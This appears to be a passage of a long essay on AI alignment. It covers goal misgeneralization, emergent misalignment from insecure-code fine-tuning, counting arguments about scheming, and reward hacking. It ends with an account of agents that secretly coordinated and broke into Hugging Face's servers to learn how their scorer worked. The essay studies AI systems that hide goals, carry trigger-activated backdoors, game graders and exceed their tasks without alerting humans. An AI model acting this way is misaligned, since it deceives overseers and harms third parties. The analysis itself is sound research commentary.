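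The fix required surprisingly little change to the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The agent could have learned to run right except in levels resembling the unusual ones, or to search only the rightmost fifth, and either rule would have fitted its training, but it learned the rule that a person would have guessed. This is good evidence for the optimists, and anyone who thinks that training leaves a network's goals largely undetermined has to account for it.

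In other games in the same study, agents did not always generalise as intended. A mouse that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a larger area around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Either choice was reasonable because training had never indicated whether colour or shape mattered, but a developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would usually have got the wrong behaviour. In a third game, the agent earned points only by opening chests with keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare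 keys were worthless and fetching them delayed its reward.

These agents were small networks that started with no prior information about coins or cheese. A language model has been trained on millions of pages in which people say what they want, which ought to help it infer the intended rule. But CoinRun was easy to fix because the researchers could see both rules and knew which one they wanted.

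### The button and the happy person

In Marks's thumbs-up example, the button press and the person's happiness always go together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. Adding a few training examples where they don't should fix the problem here too.

In CoinRun, though, the agent earns points for reaching the coin wherever it is, so moving the coin during training teaches the agent to seek coins. In Marks's example, the reward depends on which button the person presses. If the model's answer contains a subtle error and the person is fooled into pressing thumbs-up, the two rules conflict and the reward teaches the model the wrong one.

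In the earlier version of the example, the model's enthusiasm was *ah* + *bt*, with *h* for the person's happiness and *t* for the button, and training ended with *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.8. For the fooled person, *h* counts as 0, because the answer does not give them what they wanted. The button sets both *t* and the target to 1, so the output is 0.8 and the error is 0.04. The slope for *a* is zero and the slope for *b* is −0.4, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises *b* to 0.84. The output in ordinary cases is now 1.04, slightly too high, so gradient descent lowers both weights a little. If the two kinds of case keep alternating, *b* approaches 1 and *a* approaches 0, which means the person's happiness stops affecting the model's enthusiasm.

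If a careful checker caught the error and set the target to 0, the same process would drive *b* to 0 and *a* to 1. So sensible generalisation can lead to either result, depending on whether the people who give the rewards can recognise the cases that matter. The preference task in the weak-to-strong experiments imitates this situation, and the students did worst on that task.

Marks allowed that developers might avoid this problem by stopping training before the model becomes clever enough to deceive anybody, but he wanted a stronger case that its good behaviour would be firm enough by then. The weak-to-strong students give this idea some support, since they improved before they got worse, but choosing when to stop required the correct answers. Marks also thought people gave little reason for optimism, because many become addicted to things, which looks to him like forming a drive to stimulate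 the brain's reward circuitry directly.

### Insecure code

In 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task had changed its behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each reply was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began to answer unrelated questions by declaring that AI should enslave humans, recommending crimes or praising Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which the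 researchers call emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to use in a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have in the training examples. A programmer who secretly inserts a vulnerability into someone's code probably means harm, unlike one who supplies a flawed example on request.

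Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although it only scores the model's answers and gives it no malicious text to copy. When the researchers mixed bad examples with good ones, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was bad, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad.

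Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment. They took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought the figure down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers warn that their result does not mean light fine-tuning can cure every kind of misalignment.

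Both optimists and pessimists can use these findings. Optimists can say that the network responded as a sensible reader would, treating hidden flaws as a sign of bad character and requested flaws as innocent, and that it generalised from good examples as readily as from bad ones. If good conduct in one area is linked to good conduct in others inside a network, developers don't have to train each area separately, and a small correction in one will improve the others. Pessimists can say that the researchers wanted a model that wrote insecure code and got one that praised Nazis, and that they learned this only by asking it about other subjects. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so ordinary questions might never have revealed the problem.

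Both readings are fair, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can make it malicious about as easily as its developer can make it decent again. In the same 2023 discussion, Belrose said she leaned towards publishing weights, with reservations, and thought people generally exaggerated the danger of misuse.

### Characters learned from text

One explanation for emergent misalignment starts with the many characters in pretraining text. To predict what a villain, a nurse or a sarcastic reviewer will say next, a network has to learn how each talks and behaves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A forum version compares the network to an actor or author who can produce a vast range of characters.

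On this account, fine-tuning acts somewhat like evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw in its code. One hidden flaw shifts the odds to 1 to 1,000, and four make them even. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. The numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation reproduces the pattern in the control experiments.

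Wang and colleagues looked for the characters represented in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many components, few of which are active at once. One component, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The component also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed every test of its answers. Several other influential components were related to sarcasm.

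Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single component in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful components, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The villainous personas may well come from human stories, but the question-and-answer format, or something about machine-written prose, also seems to matter in making a model adopt one.

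If training selects among characters, developers could try to supply better ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and adding ones about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences without removing them. This is the most direct evidence that stories about AI affect what AI does, but the models were small and the added documents were synthetic, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary human writing about AI contributes.

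Some generalisation is harder to explain in terms of characters. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, made malicious by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, though no sensible person would infer a bad character from them. In 2023, Belrose had suggested that developers who feared something nefarious had survived fine-tuning could generate text with the fine-tuned model and train a new network on it from scratch. The experiment didn't test that procedure, but it gives a reason to check whether the text would pass the problem on to the new network.

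### Human or alien preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that training will give AI preferences very unlike ours. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who love ice cream. This would have been hard to predict, and they think a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict.

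Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution is a bad comparison because it can act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in a lifetime, while gradient descent acts on every weight. They consider the way a brain learns a closer parallel. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. Belrose had made the related suggestion in 2023 that networks trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values.

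The two sides also disagree about what six cases listed in an online appendix to the book show. The cases include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour looks just like what alien drives would produce. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and that every case is recognisably human, since even Hitler was a person.

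Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the character of the failures. Emergent misalignment resembles a human idea of villainy closely enough that researchers can identify a villain persona inside the network. The number sequences are the best counterexample, but even they transmitted a familiar kind of malice, though in an unfamiliar way. The CoinRun agent's tendency to head for the right-hand wall is stranger, but that agent was not trained on any text.

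The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because a model trained repeatedly to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings in homemade biscuits, since a poisoner would bring them too. They say the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They are right that a theory compatible with every observation gains no support from any of them. But people have long experience of colleagues, and very little of AI systems that could get away with causing such harm. The CoinRun agent looked like a coin collector in every training level, so its training record was also a noisy source of evidence about its goal. Moving the coin provided better evidence.

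People still disagree about whether anyone will be able to test if a very powerful AI has learned the goal its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers must get alignment right while the AI is too weak to resist, and that their methods must then work the first time on one that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to shut down as Microsoft, which can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world. They think developers could find and correct mistakes during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This seems plausible for mistakes that show up during the period, but developers would have less chance to correct a preference that matters only once an AI can overpower people.

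A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI that is morally similar to them. This argument has some force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who at one point favour enhancing human intelligence, but it doesn't answer the reader, who wouldn't trust a superintelligent human either.

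## Does the number of possible bad goals make a scheming AI likely?

If an AI had a preference that mattered only once it could overpower people, it might hide that preference until then. Some researchers expect this kind of scheming because so many goals would lead to it, while only a few are the goals developers intended. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples would both have reason to hide their goals by behaving well in training.

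Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods on long real-world tasks. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on this kind of counting. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

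### The argument step by step

To illustrate the argument, Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the stretch of time whose results affect its training.

1. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It must want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips or as much happiness as possible over all of time, and collect coins now to gain power later.
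3. So more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The second step holds only if scheming would help the model achieve its goal. The model has to know that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and expect good behaviour now to bring it power later. Carlsmith has doubts about the last condition, since training might keep changing the model's goal even while it behaves well, so that scheming would fail to protect the goal.

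Carlsmith doesn't accept the fourth step as it stands either. He calls the direct move from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument. The same reasoning would suggest that factories probably won't make cars, because most arrangements of car parts are not a car. He prefers a version he calls hazy, which he admits is informal: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid them all.

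### Why the weights matter more than the count

A toy case with invented numbers shows what the strict version leaves out. Suppose 100 goals would all produce perfect behaviour in training, and one is the intended goal while the other 99 are scheming goals. If training is equally likely to land on any of them, the chance of a schemer is 99%.

Now suppose training favours the intended goal by 1,000 to 1 over each rival. The intended goal has a weight of 1,000 and the rivals have a combined weight of 99, so the chance of getting the intended goal is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. If training favours it by only 10 to 1, the chance is 10/109, or about 9%. The number of bad goals is the same in each case, so we can't work out how likely a bad goal is from the number alone. We also need the weights.

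Carlsmith makes the same point with a much larger number. If there were 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the goals still in contention, 100 extra steps would cancel the schemers' advantage. A very large training run may take more than a million steps.

However, as with the agent Samin imagined, a schemer that gives the same answers as an honest model gets the same score. The 100 steps would have to act on some other difference, such as the extra thinking a schemer has to do, which might affect the score only slightly.

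### The same argument applied to ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope try to discredit the argument by applying it to overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises must answer new problems correctly, while one that overfits can answer them in almost any way, so there are far more ways to overfit. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

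Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set contained only 992 problems, so a function that gets all of those right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits. The share of them that would get even half of the new problems right was too small for their software to compute, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

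Belrose and Pope show that real networks can represent the bad functions, citing work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on problems outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well. In one example, ordinary training passed among many of these bad solutions and ended at a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

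An early critic of Carlsmith's report had made a similar point about image generators. Nobody expects a generator to draw a llama in its early layers and then delete it before producing the picture the user asked for, even though there are many pictures of llamas it could draw and delete, and "just one" network that simply draws the requested picture.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But it gives the wrong answer if the possibilities are all the angles at which a die could come to rest, since a die almost never stops on a corner. The rule also gives any event a probability of 50% if the only possibilities we list are that it happens and that it doesn't.

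I think this attack on the strict argument succeeds, because counting functions fails badly in a case where we can check the answer. It is less successful against scheming itself. People can detect overfitting by trying new problems, but a competent schemer would get those right too. The success of ordinary learning therefore shows that training strongly favors some networks over others, but not whether it favors a schemer or a non-schemer when both pass the test.

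### Does an AI have a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope's second objection is meant to apply even if we accept a narrower version of the principle. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and the contents of that slot determined everything it did, we might spread our probability evenly over the possible contents. Belrose and Pope think that networks are not built like this, because keeping an all-purpose planner that could serve any goal is inefficient. They think a network instead learns many habits that suit different situations, which people may later describe as a goal.

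They give the example of hospital software that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software would pick one that the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. The patient would go untreated, but the software would not be scheming, for example by blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

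Carlsmith replied that people often act because of a goal they have in mind. For example, someone books a flight to New York because they want to be there. If an AI plans like that, it makes sense to ask which goals it has. He agreed that scheming would be a far stranger hypothesis for an AI that was only loosely goal-directed. The objection is therefore stronger against worries about chatbots than against worries about systems that can carry out long plans of their own.

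### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work on deceptive AI Carlsmith discusses at length, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but said he had never done it. He counts algorithms, or the settings of a network's weights that implement them. This gives a different result because many settings can produce the same behaviour, and generally more settings produce a simple behaviour than a complex one.

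Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every program is 20 bits long. If a job requires 12 particular bits, the other eight can be anything, so 2^8 = 256 programs do the job. If it requires all 20, only one program does. A rule for addition takes fewer bits than a long list of arbitrary answers, so more programs add than memorise. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect networks that generalise, and the parody about overfitting no longer works.

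The same count could favour scheming. Suppose each program is 20 bits long and a helpful AI needs 12 particular bits to specify helpfulness, which leaves eight free. A schemer needs ten bits to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, whatever the goal is, and the other ten can specify any goal. There are then 1,024 schemers and 256 helpful AIs, so 80% of these programs scheme. If the scheming part needs 14 bits instead, there are only 64 schemers, or 20%.

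Byrnes sided with Hubinger in a later comment on the essay. He pictured a program that reads "The goal is" and then takes whatever random bits come next in memory. He answered the objection that deception requires complicated planning by saying that the discussion is about powerful AI, which we are already assuming can plan and deceive. On that view, a schemer doesn't need to acquire planning ability separately, which removes much of that burden, though Byrnes recognised that using the ability would still be a burden.

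Belrose asked to see the actual count. She pointed out that Hubinger's version relied on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight and that no real computer can carry out. Hubinger conceded that it is wrong about neural networks in many ways, and said he would rather use the most realistic model of training that is still simple enough to reason about. She suggested a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. He liked the idea, but said it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level mathematics. So nobody in the exchange could carry out the version of the counting argument that survives the parody.

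### What to believe without knowing

Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope was about how to reason when we don't know what training favours. In his example, Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he may well have eaten Chinese food. We then learn that he played golf the week before, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about what he did that week, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should make us confident that he didn't eat Chinese food on Saturday.

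He also asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle of indifference. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it is natural to suspect them all equally, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. He argued that to show training avoids schemers, one has to name a property that training selects for and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers may have it too.

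I think Carlsmith is right that one failure of counting doesn't justify a figure like 0.1%, but his analogy understates how relevant that failure is. We can learn little about Bob's taste in food from golf, whereas the training that avoids overfitting is the same process that would have to produce a schemer. So the failure should reduce our confidence in counts of goals, though not necessarily our concern about the models.

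Another commenter thought the record was less encouraging than it looks. Early attempts at training networks presumably did overfit, and people then worked hard to find remedies. The commenter argued that nobody has yet found the remedies for scheming, so we should compare ourselves with the researchers who didn't yet know how to prevent overfitting. The commenter admitted to not knowing the history well, but a footnote in Belrose and Pope gives the point some support. They write that wider networks never do worse than narrow ones when researchers scale the starting weights and learning rate to suit the width. The researchers who found these remedies could also see overfitting in their test results, and scheming may not be visible in the same way.

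### Short descriptions and shallow circuits

The missing weights depend on training's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it to one solution over another when both fit the data. Two accounts of these biases support opposite conclusions about whether a scheming AI is likely.

On the first, training favours solutions with short descriptions. This might help schemers, because they can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an honest model needs the goal the developers specified. Carlsmith accepts this but estimates the advantage is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer probably wouldn't save even that much, since it has to understand honesty to fake it. It would save only on whatever connects the concept to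 its motives. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, so the saving might be around 50 weights.

If simplicity determined which goals models acquire, we should also expect schemers with very odd goals. Carlsmith imagines that maximising hydrogen is the simplest long-term goal. A model trained only to collect coins would then end up with that goal, which he finds hard to believe.

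Belrose and Pope offer the second account. They describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They also point to the bias toward smooth functions that Belrose had already found reassuring. A schemer has to behave well in test after test and then completely differently because of some subtle sign that it could now escape, so on this account training should disfavour scheming.

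Both points are weaker for some systems than for others. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can build a long chain from many short steps, although people may be able to read the chain. The bias toward smoothness doesn't prevent sudden changes in behavior. Betley and colleagues' models learned such a change, misbehaving only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, though researchers had trained them to do so. The bias makes a hidden switch less likely to appear unless training encourages it, but nobody has shown how much less likely.

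Carlsmith tried to compare the benefit of a schemer's simpler goal with the burden of its extra reasoning. He supposed that a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them. The extra reasoning would then use about 0.1% of the network's computation, while the simpler goal would free up at most 0.0001% of its weights. He concluded that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, which counts against schemers. The comparison might not hold for a model with a memory, which could make the decision once and store it. He also thought that both effects could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

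Developers could use this, however. They could put models under time pressure, make them plan in writing that people can read, or set better traps so that a schemer has to think harder about whether an opportunity is real. Each of these would help by making scheming harder, as long as it didn't also make the model much less useful.

### The order in which a model learns

All of these counts compare finished models without considering how training reached them. Carlsmith complained that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments that consider the training path. In one, a model picks up an ambitious long-term goal early on because the goal happens to produce good behaviour. Only later does the model understand that it is in training, which gives it a reason to protect the goal. In the other, the model still has a slightly wrong goal when it begins to understand its situation, and gradient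 descent can most easily improve the model's score by turning it into a schemer. So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them is likely to be close to the one the model already has.

Both arguments still rely partly on counting. But the path training takes gives some support to Pope's hope that models will learn human values before they become dangerous. Carlsmith notes that until a model understands its situation, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it makes the model sacrifice immediate reward. By the time the model could scheme, its habits may already be close to the ones its developers want, and a small correction might be easier than turning it into a schemer. He still found both arguments worrying, especially if developers deliberately train for long-term goals.

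### Turner's memo and a paradox about circles

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) quoted Belrose and Pope's essay before they published it and agreed that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence of scheming. Turner had written two papers on the tendency of goal-seeking systems to seek power, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He wrote that a better argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, and that nobody understands networks well enough to do that. He thought that people who gave up the counting argument could rely much more on experiments with future models.

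His claim is narrower than the title suggests. It covers models that get pretraining and a little RLHF, but not systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Carlsmith's 25% is for models trained on long real-world tasks, and he expects developers to have good reasons to build such models. Both could therefore be right about the systems they had in mind.

A more recent essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the trouble. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance along a radius and draw the chord at right angles there, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at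 random from inside the circle. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so the probability is undefined until we specify how the chord is chosen. The essay argues that the same is true of choosing a mind "at random".

A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing goals, unless someone built in a preference for them. The essay's author replied with an analogy to evolution. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet mice have legs, because evolution selects for them. The author argued that we don't know how hard it is to set up training that selects as reliably for AI that doesn't kill us.

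Both still thought that counts provide some evidence, and the commenter said that almost all the work is in establishing how training changes the starting odds. That seems a fair assessment of the argument. If many goals would lead an AI to behave well for bad reasons, its good behaviour in training isn't enough to show that its reasons are good. But we can't use the argument to calculate how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's 25% is at least 250 times Belrose and Pope's figure, and the difference comes from judgements about training that neither side has been able to test on an AI capable of scheming well.

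## Do the training methods still work on the most capable AI agents?

Nobody has tested the competing estimates of scheming on an AI that could scheme well, but by 2026 developers had plenty of experience with the easier question of whether their newest systems follow instructions. In 2023 Pope saw each OpenAI model become more robustly aligned than the last, but those models answered questions in a chat window. Their successors also work as agents, pursuing a task for hours or days by running programs, editing files and sometimes using the internet. In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers, although nobody had asked them to.

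### From rated replies to finished tasks

RLHF rewards replies that people would probably prefer. It is hard to apply to an agent that has spent six hours repairing a large program, because few people could judge the repair by reading it. So developers also use reinforcement learning on outcomes. The agent attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader checks each result, for instance by running a set of tests. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Flattery has no effect on the grader, but the grader checks only what its author thought to check, so an agent that deletes the failing tests may score as well as one that fixes the program.

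Training strengthens an agent's tendency to cheat in this way whenever cheating earns more reward on average than honest work. Suppose an agent cheats with probability *p* and otherwise works honestly, with average rewards of *C* for cheating and *H* for honest work. Its expected reward is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*H*. If *d* measures the agent's tendency to cheat, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*d*), the slope of the expected reward with respect to *d* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*C* − *H*). This slope is positive when *C* is greater than *H*, so training the agent to increase its reward raises *d*.

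On a hard task where cheating succeeds 90% of the time and honest work 10%, *C* − *H* is 0.8. The slope is about 0.008 when the agent cheats in 1% of its attempts and 0.2, or 25 times as steep, when it cheats in half of them. A habit that testers hardly see early in training can therefore spread quickly later. On an easy task where honest work succeeds 95% of the time, more often than cheating, the slope is negative and training discourages cheating. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so training makes cheating more common if it ever works.

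Developers can add a second grader that looks for cheating, but it has to be very good. If it catches four out of five successful cheats and gives them no reward, cheating on the hard task still earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 for honest work. It would have to catch about 89% of them for honest work to earn as much reward. Below that rate, training also makes the agent better at the kinds of cheating the grader misses.

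Marks described a similar problem in the 2023 comments on Byrnes, when he distinguished what looks good to evaluators from what they actually want. He worried that models would learn to slip subtle errors past their overseers, or to tamper with the sensors that overseers use to evaluate results. His overseers were human, but the argument applies to any judge that a model can fool. He was mainly worried about AI much smarter than the smartest people, working in the wider world and often interacting with other AI systems, where people would find it hard to monitor what it did. He was "very optimistic" about language models not much smarter than people.

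### How reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to hack its rewards, for example by deleting tests, can also become misaligned in situations unrelated to the task. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use on their products. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had become misaligned in a similar way, but researchers wrote or collected the bad examples for those experiments. In Anthropic's study, the model produced the bad behaviour itself because that behaviour was rewarded.

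*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same connection by comparing training runs. Misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its rewards, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to. This suggests that reward hacking, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the rise, although the evidence is a correlation.

The simplest remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a passage to the training prompt that presents hacking as acceptable in this setting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. This fits the account of training as a choice among characters, because cheating with permission isn't evidence of a bad character.

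It is encouraging that such a simple measure works. But it addresses only the spread of bad behaviour, so the developer may still have a model that hacks its rewards. It may also be less effective than the scores suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model could do well on ordinary questions but misbehave when something in the prompt sets it off.

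*Shallow Beliefs* also describes a more ambitious remedy that failed. The researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief significantly more often than the original model, even in debate and under hostile prompting, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But when it later learned to hack, the belief did not prevent broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues had reduced misalignment with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, so such documents can influence behaviour. Still, a model's stated beliefs about its conduct seem to be a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

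### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called the flag. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended most of them to work alone, without internet access.

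Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Greenblatt, by then chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

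Early accounts suggested a fairly innocent motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The METR and Redwood investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, came to a different conclusion. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mostly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

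The agents could already work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore tried to make their results appear legitimate and looked for clues on how to do so at Hugging Face. The version OpenAI used did not check how flags were obtained. Many agents could have submitted a correct flag days earlier and received full marks, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

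The agents also knew that it was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

According to OpenAI's analysis, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If an agent can't solve a task honestly, it can only succeed by cheating. But ExploitGym was a test, so the agents must have learned to cheat earlier, in training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed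 the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent whose task was to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some of them gave up their own chance of a good score to help the others. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their attempts, and one with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early so that the rest could learn from the result. OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes this training generalised to agents working on separate tasks. The July agents' behaviour also fits Marks's guess that AI systems would come to care about each other, although the training is a more direct explanation.

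Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so the explanation of that comes from OpenAI itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the causes.

### Bad aims and weak barriers

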